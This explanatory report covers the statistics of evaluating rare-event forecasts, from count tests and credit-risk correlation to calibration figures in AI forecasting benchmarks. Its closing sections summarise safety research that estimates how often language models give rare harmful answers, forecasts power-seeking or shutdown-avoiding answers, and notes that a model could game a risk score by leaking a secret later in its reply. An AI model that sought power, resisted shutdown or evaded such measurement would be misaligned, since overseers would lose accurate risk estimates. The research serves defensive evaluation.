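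Even if a forecaster greatly exaggerates the risk, events may still occur. If the true probability is 0.01%, a tenth of the forecast, the chance of no events in 3,000 questions is only 74%. If it is 0.05%, half the forecast, the chance is 22%. A test with 80% power against this twofold overstatement needs about 19,000 questions and rejects the forecast if there are 12 events or fewer. That is twice as many questions as a test against a twofold understatement needs, because the lower true risk produces fewer events.

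### Sample sizes in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem in external validation, when they test a published risk model on new patients. The traditional rule is to include at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who did not. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, trace this rule to work by Harrell and by Vergouwe. Vergouwe's team calculated how many patients a study would need to detect a specified difference in a model's performance with 80% power.

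Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested the rule on the records of more than two million British patients. They evaluated six models of heart disease and diabetes risk on samples containing 5 to 1,000 events, drawing 10,000 samples of each size. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. With ten or fewer events, they could barely assess calibration. For one heart disease model, even samples with 1,000 events did not show the full extent of its overestimates at high risks.

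Published studies often have far fewer events than this. Collins and colleagues cite one validation with eight deaths and another with a single event. The single-event study reported perfect discrimination, with a confidence interval of zero width.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, illustrate the noise with a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients and about 43 events on average. They generated the outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was perfectly calibrated, but the 100 calibration curves still varied widely. At predicted risks below 5%, the curves ranged from 0 to about 30%, and at a predicted risk of 90%, they ranged from about 60% to 100%.

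The rules of 100 and 200 events ignore how widely the predictions are spread. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, therefore replace them with a simulation for each study:

1. The researcher specifies the expected distribution of predictions, any expected miscalibration, and how narrow the confidence intervals should be.
2. The computer generates many artificial data sets of a given size and calculates the average width of the intervals.
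3. The researcher changes the size until the intervals are narrow enough.

In their own simulations, precise estimates of calibration often required more than 200 events.

Pavlou and colleagues derive formulas that avoid the simulation and show why the spread matters. For rare events, the standard error of the calibration intercept, which measures whether forecasts are too high or too low overall, is about 1/√E, where E is the expected number of events. The standard error of the calibration slope, which measures whether forecasts are too extreme, is about 1/(s√E) if the log-odds of the forecasts are normally distributed with standard deviation s. A standard error of 0.15 therefore requires about 45 events for the intercept, and for the slope about 45 if s is 1 or 180 if s is 0.5. For base rates between 5% and 30%, Pavlou and colleagues report 50 to 100 events for the intercept and 40 to 280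 for the slope.

At a base rate of 0.1%, a target of 100 events requires about 100,000 questions, and a target of 200 requires about 200,000. These targets are much higher than those in the power table because they are for estimating a whole calibration curve, or several performance measures, with reasonable precision. The count test only checks whether the total number of events is surprising, so two events can be enough.

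### Errors that no sample can reveal

Some miscalibration is undetectable even with unlimited data. Suppose a forecaster gives a thousand different probabilities, all close to 0.5%, and a separate coin toss for each one decides whether the true risk is zero or twice the forecast. Every forecast is wrong by about half a percentage point. But for an analyst who doesn't know how the coins landed, the events are independent and each has exactly the forecast probability. A test that rejects calibrated forecasts 5% of the time therefore also rejects these miscalibrated forecasts 5% of the time, averaged over the coin tosses.

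*T-Cal* proves a general version of this result. If the analyst assumes only that the true frequency is a continuous function of the forecast, the function can swing above and below the diagonal so rapidly that the errors cancel within any range wide enough to contain several forecasts. At any sample size, any test with a 5% false-alarm rate will, in the worst case, miss an average error of 10 percentage points with probability at least 95%.

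An assumption of smoothness makes detection possible. If the error cannot change much between one forecast and a slightly higher one, the analyst can combine the outcomes of neighbouring forecasts. For yes/no questions, the smallest error that a test can reliably detect then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2s/(4s + 1))

where s now measures smoothness. When s is 1, which means that the error changes at no more than some fixed rate, halving the detectable error takes 5.7 times as much data. For very smooth errors the figure approaches four, as it does when the analyst estimates a single number.

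The analyst supplies this assumption, and *T-Cal* acknowledges that it is hard to verify on real data. The guarantee of detection also requires forecasts that cover the whole range from 0 to 100% fairly evenly. Forecasts of catastrophes cluster near zero, so the theorem gives no minimum number of events for them. The count test relies on a much stronger assumption, that the forecasts err mostly in one direction. B satisfies it, but the fourth forecaster, who swaps risks of 0.1% and 0.9%, does not.

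### When one cause decides many questions

All these numbers assume independent outcomes. A single war could decide ten questions about oil prices, refugees and closed shipping routes, and the ten positives would then be closer to one event than to ten. If the outcomes of m questions have a pairwise correlation of c, they carry about as much information about the average risk as

m/[1 + (m − 1)c]

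independent questions. With ten questions, this is 1.8 if c is 0.5 and exactly one if c is 1.

Suppose B's thousand questions form 100 groups of ten, and a single cause decides all ten outcomes in each group. If one group produces ten positives, an analyst who assumes independence will calculate a p-value of about 2 in 10 billion. But if B's 0.05% is right, the probability that at least one of the 100 groups produces ten positives is 4.9%.

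Credit risk provides data on a milder kind of dependence, because a recession raises every borrower's risk at once. Blöchlinger models this with a common factor that averages 1 and multiplies every borrower's default probability. Among companies rated by Standard & Poor's, the yearly default rate averaged 1.54% with a standard deviation of 1.05%, or 68% of the average. The next table shows the effect of applying a common factor with the same relative variation to A's thousand forecasts of 0.5%. The factor is assumed to follow a gamma distribution, a standard choice in credit models.

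| If A is right | Independent outcomes | Common factor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the count | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Chance of no event | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Chance of 11 or more events | 1.4% | 9.9% |
| Counts that a two-sided 5% test accepts | 1 to 10 | 0 to 15 |

An analyst who assumed independence would wrongly reject A 17% of the time instead of 2%. The result against B is more robust, because five events still give a p-value of 0.0015 with the common factor, compared with 0.00017 without it.

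The relative uncertainty of the count is now √(1/E + 0.68²), so adding questions from the same year cannot bring it below 68%. Adding more years reduces it if the common factor is independent from one year to the next, but even with unlimited questions, it would take about 21 years to reach 15%.

Blöchlinger argues that a good forecaster's errors in different years must be uncorrelated, because each new forecast should already take account of earlier outcomes. The errors can be correlated if the forecaster states a long-run average and rarely revises it. Casellina and colleagues note that the default probabilities banks report to regulators are averages of this kind. A run of bad years can then push several yearly default counts above the forecast for the same reason.

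In Blöchlinger's simulations of 1,000 borrowers over five years, strong correlation between defaults (20% in the standard credit model) led two common tests to reject perfectly calibrated forecasts about 75% of the time instead of 5%. His own test allows for correlation and avoids these false alarms, but it loses power as correlation rises. He applied it to forecasts that averaged 1.5% when the true average was 2%. With 20 years of data (about 400 expected defaults), it almost always detected the error if defaults were independent, but missed it more than half the time under strong correlation.

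In a passage Blöchlinger quotes, the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005) described a trade-off among the existing tests. Tests that assume independence reject even good rating systems, while those that allow for correlation detect only "relatively obvious cases of rating system miscalibration". Blöchlinger reports that his test is more powerful than existing ones because it treats errors in different years as uncorrelated. The problem is harder for AI risk questions because nobody has decades of yearly rates from which to estimate the correlation.

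### Passing a test is not evidence of calibration

The count test is easy to pass when the record is short. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% on each of a hundred questions when the true probability is 1%. The test rejects the forecasts only if at least two events occur, so the forecaster passes 74% of the time despite understating the risk by a factor of ten.

Casellina and colleagues give an example in which only the sample size varies. A bank states a default probability of 0.83%, and 0.92% of borrowers default. The forecast passes the binomial test with 500 or 3,000 borrowers and fails with 50,000.

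*T-Cal* warns against treating a failure to reject calibration as acceptance of it, but suggests that one may treat the classifier as calibrated until contrary evidence appears. This rule is reasonable for an image classifier tested on thousands of pictures but poor for catastrophic risk, because a forecaster who says the risk is negligible could keep passing the test for decades.

Showing that a forecast is adequate requires a reversed test, in which the null hypothesis is that the forecast is inadequate. Suppose the aim is again to show that the true probability is between half and twice the forecast, with a 5% error rate at each limit. If a forecast of 0.1% is exactly right, the test needs about 20,000 questions, or 20 expected events, for 80% power. The forecast passes if 16 to 29 events occur.

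A forecasts a 0.5% risk on each of a thousand questions. At least six events would have to occur to rule out a true risk of 0.25% or less, and no more than four could occur if the result is to rule out a true risk of 1% or more. No count satisfies both conditions, so no outcome could show that A's forecasts are right to within a factor of two.

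## How do AI forecasting evaluations measure calibration, and what would their figures show for rare events?

Most evaluations of AI forecasters measure calibration with ECE, and few include an estimate of how much of the result could be due to chance. The events in their questions typically happen 10% to 40% of the time, far more often than catastrophes do. The lowest ECE in the evaluations below is 1.6%. Forecaster C, who gives 0% to events with a 0.5% risk, would have an ECE of about 0.5% with ten equal-width bins, and so would look better calibrated than any of these AI systems despite denying the risk.

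### What the evaluations report

Three of the evaluations use questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which collects live questions from the exchange Kalshi. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which also uses Kalshi questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses resolved questions from Polymarket.

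The other two concern risk more directly. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained a language model to forecast disruptions from news. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, asked panels of language models for estimates that could be used in cyber risk modeling.

| Evaluation | Size | How often events happened | Bins | Reported ECE | Uncertainty |
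|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Prophet Arena | 72,136 yes/no markets under 1,367 events | Not listed with the scores | 10 points wide | 4.1% to 6.7% for five highlighted models | For the Brier score, not for ECE |
| Nel, KalshiBench | 300 questions | 40% | Ten equal-width | 12.0% to 39.5% | None |
| Turtel and colleagues, supply chains | 452 test questions | 10.4% | Not stated | 5.3% after training, 17.4% before | None |
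| Li and colleagues, Polymarket | 3,000 questions, half of them after the models' training | About 32% or 68% | Not stated | None (Brier score instead) | For the Brier score and its components |
| Lorenz and Fritz, cyber benchmarks | 30, 20 and 23 success rates | 0% to 90% on one benchmark | Ten equal-width | 1.6% to 4.5% | Simulated range for a perfect panel |

### Questions at middling probabilities

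ECE is a reasonable measure when there are many questions and most forecasts are well away from 0 and 100%. Suppose N independent questions fill M bins equally and all the forecasts are close to p. If each bin expects at least several events, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about

0.8·√[M·p(1 − p)/N].

With ten bins and a p of 40%, about 960 questions reduce this noise to 4 percentage points, a tenth of p. With a p of 0.5%, reducing the noise to a tenth of p takes about 127,000 questions, which would contain some 640 events.

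KalshiBench has only 300 questions, but the calibration errors measured on it are large. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ECE of the five models, at 12.0%. If its forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the outcomes independent, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 5.8%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, given how the forecasts were spread over the bins. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the whole 12%.

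Nel also publishes the number of forecasts, the average forecast and the event frequency in every bin, so a reader can test the low forecasts separately. Claude gave 36 questions a probability below 10%, with an average of 5.4%. This implies 1.9 events, but seven occurred. If the forecasts were right, the probability of seven or more events would be about 0.3%. The exact 95% interval for the event frequency is 8% to 36%, so Claude's low forecasts were too low. But the 5.4% average is still more than ten times the risk in the thousand-question example, and the bin doesn't separate forecasts of 1% from forecasts of 9%.

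GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE, at 39.5%, and Nel concludes that extended reasoning can make calibration worse. But the model may have misread the prompt. KalshiBench asks a model for a "yes" or "no" answer and then for its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer is "yes". A model that gives "no" a 90% probability should therefore enter 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but entered a number below 50 only once, which suggests that it was reporting confidence in whichever answer it gave.

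Its numbers averaged about 80, and 65% of its answers were correct. If it did read the prompt that way, its ECE could be as low as about 15%. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the same mismatch, with 204 "no" answers but only 42 numbers below 50. Claude's counts nearly match, with 191 "no" answers and 177 numbers below 50. The ranking may therefore depend partly on how each model understood the instructions, which nobody could tell from the ECE figures alone.

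Prophet Arena is much larger, but its markets are not independent. A question about who will win a championship has one market for each team, and at most one of them can resolve as "yes". With ten equally full bins and an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, the noise in ECE would be about 0.4 percentage points if all 72,136 markets were independent, and about 3 points if each of the 1,367 events counted as a single question. Yang and colleagues rank Claude Sonnet 4 first at 4.1%, followed by GPT-5 at 4.2% and Grok-4 at 4.3%. Without confidence intervals, these 0.1-point leads are little evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

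They also report that OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model, was almost always right in the bins below 10% and above 90%. That is good evidence about most of their questions, three-quarters of which were about sports, but it would not be enough for rare events. A forecaster who says 5% when the risk is 0.5% is also almost always right in this sense, because the event almost never happens. The models also saw the market prices, so some of their calibration may have come from the traders.

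The Polymarket study uses Brier scores instead of ECE. Li and colleagues gave six models only the question and compared their scores with that of a forecaster who always states the base rate. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the base-rate forecaster scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, with 95% intervals that excluded 0.216. A small Qwen model did worse than the base-rate forecaster. For a Claude Opus model, the reliability component of the Brier score was 0.012, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.021. Its square root is 0.11, so the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency was about 11 percentage points.

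The reference shows how much of a good score is due to the base rate. For rare events, nearly all of it is, which is why B's Brier score was so close to A's.

Base rates may also explain some of the differences between topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, and Li and colleagues conclude that topic matters more than model version. But in a category where 15% of the answers are "yes", always saying 15% would score 0.128, so comparing topics fairly requires a separate reference score for each one.

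### A constant forecast that beats the trained model

The supply-chain study has the lowest stated base rate of the five. Turtel and colleagues defined a disruption as an unusually large monthly rise in an index for a country or product. They trained a language model on 4,972 questions from January 2022 to September 2025, with rewards based on the logarithmic score. The 452 test questions covered the next four months and included 47 disruptions.

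Training reduced ECE from 17.4% to 5.3%, while GPT-5 had an ECE of 13.0%. The study also includes a constant reference forecast of 14.9%, the event rate in the training data, but the results table leaves its ECE blank. If identical forecasts share a bin, its ECE is the difference between 14.9% and the test event rate of 10.4%, or 4.5%, which is lower than the trained model's.

The trained model still did better than the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.079 against 0.095. The 46 questions to which it gave the highest probabilities, a tenth of the total, included 16 of the 47 events, while GPT-5's highest tenth included four. ECE does not measure this ability to discriminate between events and non-events.

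It is also unclear how much of the 5.3% calibration error is due to miscalibration rather than chance. For calibrated forecasts near the base rate, chance would produce an error of about 3.6% with ten equal-mass bins, but only 1.1% if all the forecasts fell in one bin. The study gives no binning rule, so readers can't tell which figure applies. The test also follows the same 113 countries and products for four months. One trade shock could raise many of the indexes together, so the 47 events may reflect far fewer independent causes.

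### Scalable Delphi and the risks nobody can observe

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, collects estimates and reasons from experts, shows them an anonymous summary and lets them revise. Lorenz and Fritz replace the experts with language models playing roles such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They want to estimate quantities such as the probability that a ransomware attack on a hospital succeeds. Nobody can observe that probability, so they check the method on the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity benchmarks, which are observable.

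For each check, the researchers hide one success rate, show the others to a panel of five model "experts" and ask for the missing one. The panel's estimate is the average of the five answers. BountyBench supplies 30 rates, for ten agents on three kinds of task: detecting, exploiting and patching software flaws. Cybench supplies 20 and CyberGym 23. This part of the study uses a single round, so it doesn't test the feedback and revision that define the Delphi method.

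On BountyBench, GPT-5.1 had a mean absolute error of 5.7 points but an ECE of only 1.6 points. Each rate comes from 40 tasks and has equal weight, so the 4.1-point difference can only come from errors that cancel within bins. The ECE therefore doesn't mean that a typical estimate was within 1.6 points.

Some cancellation is expected because the observed rates are noisy. If the 40 tasks were independent attempts, a panel that knew each agent's underlying success rate would still miss the observed rate by about four percentage points on average.

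Lorenz and Fritz estimated the effect of noise on ECE by simulating 10,000 records in which the panel's estimates were exactly right. For BountyBench and Cybench, the upper end of the 95% range of simulated ECEs was between 3.7 and 4.8 points, and the ECEs of all five language models fell within the range. On CyberGym, where each rate comes from 1,507 tasks, the upper end was 0.6 points, and all five models exceeded it, with ECEs of 2.1 to 4.5 points. The test therefore detected miscalibration only on CyberGym, which had enough data to reveal a small error.

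This check would miss large relative errors at low rates, as BountyBench's results illustrate. Nine of its ten detection rates are 5% or less, and together the agents succeeded in 13 of 400 attempts, or 3.25%. Suppose a panel estimates each of the ten rates at 0.5%, and no other estimates fall in the lowest bin. The panel would understate the overall success rate more than sixfold, but this would add only 0.9 percentage points to its ECE, because the gap of 2.75 points applies to a third of the estimates. If the other estimates were accurate, the panel's total ECE would be well within the range expected from noise.

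The check provides evidence that the panels use relevant information. Predicting the average of the other agents gave errors of 12.3, 20.0 and 16.7 points on the three benchmarks, compared with 5.7, 4.5 and 5.6 for GPT-5.1. On Cybench, the correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.97 with full information and −0.22 when the panel was given only anonymous numbers. Memory alone doesn't explain this accuracy, because GPT-5.1's average error was 18.9 points when it had to state Cybench results without information about the other agents.

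This supports using a panel to estimate an AI agent's benchmark performance when results for similar agents are available. Forecasting a real attack is harder because it also depends on attackers' motives, defences and AI systems that may be more capable than any tested. On CyberGym, the largest deviation came when the panel had to extrapolate because the hidden agent outperformed every agent it had seen.

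The panels also disagreed most on questions of that kind. In one comparison with human experts, they estimated how many attackers would be active in a ransomware scenario, given that ten would be active without AI help. For the most capable AI system, the median estimate was 27 from the GPT-5.1 panel, 30 from the humans and 175 from the Claude Opus 4.1 panel. Accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show which is right. Lorenz and Fritz treat the benchmark check as a necessary condition, so failing it badly would be a reason to reject the method. They describe their validation as partial, and the check doesn't test the estimated probability of a successful hospital attack.

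### More capable models and the upper tail

Yes/no questions can also hide errors about how large an outcome might be. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested language models on quantities that grow quickly and may suddenly reverse. It ranked the models by their combined results on standard AI benchmarks. Each model gave five percentiles for the future value, from the 10th to the 90th. The study scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which combines Brier scores over all thresholds.

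In worlds simulated with a strategy game, more capable models tended to make worse forecasts at the longest horizon, with a rank correlation between capability and accuracy of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). On yes/no questions about the same worlds, more capable models tended to do better, with a correlation of +0.45. Both results can hold because a yes/no question has only one threshold, so a forecast that overshoots it by a factor of two can get the same Brier score as one that overshoots it by a factor of a thousand.

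The error was mainly in the 90th percentile. More capable models detected the growth and extended it further, so their upper estimates were much too high when the growth stopped. Merrill and colleagues checked this explanation with simulated epidemics. The correlation was −0.62 when cases grew exponentially before falling, but +0.61 for a series that grew linearly before a similar fall.

Another test used records of measles in American states from 1928 to 1962, without selecting for severe outbreaks. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). In a forecast of Brazilian hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6's response included the possibility that currency reform could stabilise prices, but its forecast still followed the trend. The median forecast was about seven million times too high.

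How often this happens in practice is uncertain. The series on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation were chosen because a reversal had already occurred, and influenza data showed no such effect. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 data they were seeing also reversed the pattern. The error was overestimation, so the results don't show that capable models understate catastrophes. Their higher upper estimates were closer to the actual peaks in severe measles seasons but less accurate in the more common mild seasons.

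Merrill and colleagues recommend the CRPS, the logarithmic score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. For AI risk, this would mean asking for the probabilities of at least 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, as well as the probability of any attack.

### Errors in the questions and answers

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how calibration can penalise useful forecasts. One of 100 cardinals will become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. If only identical forecasts share a bin, the second forecaster's ECE is about 1%, even though its forecasts are clearly more informative. Proper scores, for which lower is better here, rank the second forecaster first.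 Its Brier score is 0.0085 against 0.0099, and its average logarithmic score is 0.032 against 0.056.

A Brier score averaged over questions with different base rates can rank a forecaster who knows nothing about rare events above one who predicts them perfectly. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have one of 5%. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but knows only the base rate for the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but reduces the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1, which is better. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. Reporting results for rare events separately from those for common ones would also help.

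Mistakes in recording outcomes are especially harmful when nearly every answer is no. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decided the answers to generated questions. If 1% of the answers to the thousand questions were wrong, about ten non-events would be recorded as events, twice the number of real events. With about 15 recorded events, the exact count test would usually reject A, whose forecasts are correct. A person should therefore check every recorded event and a sample of the recorded non-events.

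The choice of questions can distort the base rate too. Researchers often test models on past questions to avoid waiting for outcomes, and some generate these questions from news articles, which cover events that happened more than events that didn't. Selecting only resolved questions can have the same effect. Paleka and colleagues mention a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which by 2025 could have resolved only as "yes". Similarly, a test set that included only resolved questions about whether AI will cause an epidemic before 2036 could contain only positives.

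### Forecasts below 5% in the large tournaments

Recent tournaments compare AI systems with skilled people, but their headline results don't show who is better at very low probabilities. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament with 297 scored questions from January to April 2026. About a third of the yes/no questions resolved as "yes". On 99 questions, a team of ten professional forecasters scored an average of 1.25 points more per question than a team of ten bots, with a 95% interval from −2.37 to 4.87. The published analysis breaks down results by question type (yes/no, numeric and multiple-choice) but not by stated probability.

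The score for a yes/no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the outcome. Suppose all 99 questions had a true risk of 0.5%, and the professionals forecast 0.5% while the bots forecast 0.05%. The bots would gain 0.45 points on each question without an event and lose 230 points on each question with one. There is a 61% chance that no events would occur, in which case the bots would win despite understating every risk tenfold. Their lead would also look certain, because all the scores would be equal and the usual 95% interval would have zero width.

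ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models had likely matched the superforecasters' accuracy (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Even if the two are equally accurate overall, they could differ greatly on forecasts below 5%, because those forecasts contribute little to an average score unless the event occurs. The average score also depends on the mix of questions. In the version that Paleka and colleagues examined, half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts.

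### What a report on rare-event forecasts should publish

The bin counts in KalshiBench made it possible to test Claude's low forecasts and to notice GPT-5.2's probable misreading. A report on rare events should make such checks easier by publishing:

- every forecast and outcome, with its date and the wording of the question, and a note of which questions share a cause
- the number of events that occurred
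- the number of events the forecasts imply
- an exact interval for the event frequency
- the bin rule, if the report uses bins at all, including the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal mass, how the analyst handled tied forecasts, and whether the analyst chose the rule before seeing the outcomes.

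## What can be measured when the catastrophe itself has not happened?

An analyst with no catastrophes to count can still measure how often an AI model produces a rare harmful output, how well forecasters judge the size of smaller disasters, and how accurate they are on questions that resolve within a few years. These measurements all provide more data than a record with no catastrophes, but each is evidence about catastrophic risk only under a certain condition. For the first, the tests must resemble real use; for the second, extreme events must follow the same pattern as smaller ones; and for the third, skill on near-term questions must carry over to distant ones.

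### Estimating the probability of a rare output

An analyst can send a language model the same request thousands of times, whereas next year happens only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 harmful requests and five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

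Simple counting is expensive when the probability is small. If it is 1 in 10,000, an analyst needs 100,000 samples to see about ten harmful answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, and draw samples from that version. They then give each harmful answer x the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the unsafe one. The sum of the weights divided by the number of samples estimates the original model's risk, because on average

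Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)] = Σ p(x),

where the sums run over all harmful answers.

Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights sum to 0.05, so the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would produce only 0.05 harmful answers on average. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from direct sampling.

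The estimate is correct on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the unsafe version produces some of those answers very rarely, most estimates will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights and another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. Like mistakes in recording outcomes, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases when real cases are rare.

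Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study even smaller probabilities, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, in models with one, two or four layers. Their method splits a rare event into a sequence of more likely steps. For example, nine steps that each have a 10% chance, given the step before, make a one-in-a-billion event. To compare methods, they use cases where the true probability q is known, and give an estimate p the penalty

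∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, an α of 1.5 penalizes tenfold errors in either direction equally, while an α of 2 penalizes a tenfold underestimate 4.8 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. The new method usually did best when the penalties were roughly equal, but an older method that tends to overestimate could beat it when underestimates were penalized much more heavily.

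These estimates also need error bars. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate them for estimates such as how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. They suggest combining such estimates, which cover one or a few prompts, with a method of extrapolating to the many more prompts a model receives in use.

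### Extrapolating from tests to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, provide that method. They forecast how risky the worst of n deployment queries will be from a much smaller number of test queries, m:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a response shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
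3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would score above the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line to those ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert this back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume their scores belong to the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at high scores.

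Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and in a straight-line extrapolation it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest query in 10,000, about 0.2% for the riskiest in 100,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in a million. These forecasts are sensitive to the fit. If the first figure had been 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, the forecast for a million queries would be only 0.3%.

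We can use the same line to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). This chance can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Overall, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve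 to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If nearly three-quarters of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The average error fell by 0.68 orders of magnitude as the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000.

Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and checked them for key information, with an average error of about 0.17 orders of magnitude. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, with an average error of 5 percentage points. But the probabilities in these experiments were generally much higher, and a model's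 multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do in practice.

None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires running the deployment queries. Extrapolating from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would span six orders of magnitude.

### When deployment contains something the tests did not

The most serious objection to the method is that it assumes real queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and they may not. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer still often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

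They also used risk estimates for 30% of these rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. But rewordings of the same request could fall in both parts, which made this easier than predicting the response to a new kind of request.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the extrapolation to eleven language models, using real user prompts that had been marked as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for every model.

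The forecast error can be divided into parts with different causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high, which is consistent with the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found. Curvature, where the true relationship isn't a straight line, can push the forecast either way. The third part arises when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of input that the tests missed, and this always pushes the forecast down. If such inputs make up one query in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. The tests can therefore miss these inputs even if both sets come from the same distribution.

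No forecaster can reliably predict the scores of rare inputs if the common ones carry little information about them, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecaster. Their forecastability training repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set, extrapolates from the test set to the deployment set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training the model only to leak less. A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

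A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a risk score. A model might still lower its measured risk by leaking later in its answer, because the score covers only the first word or word fragment. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer responses from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

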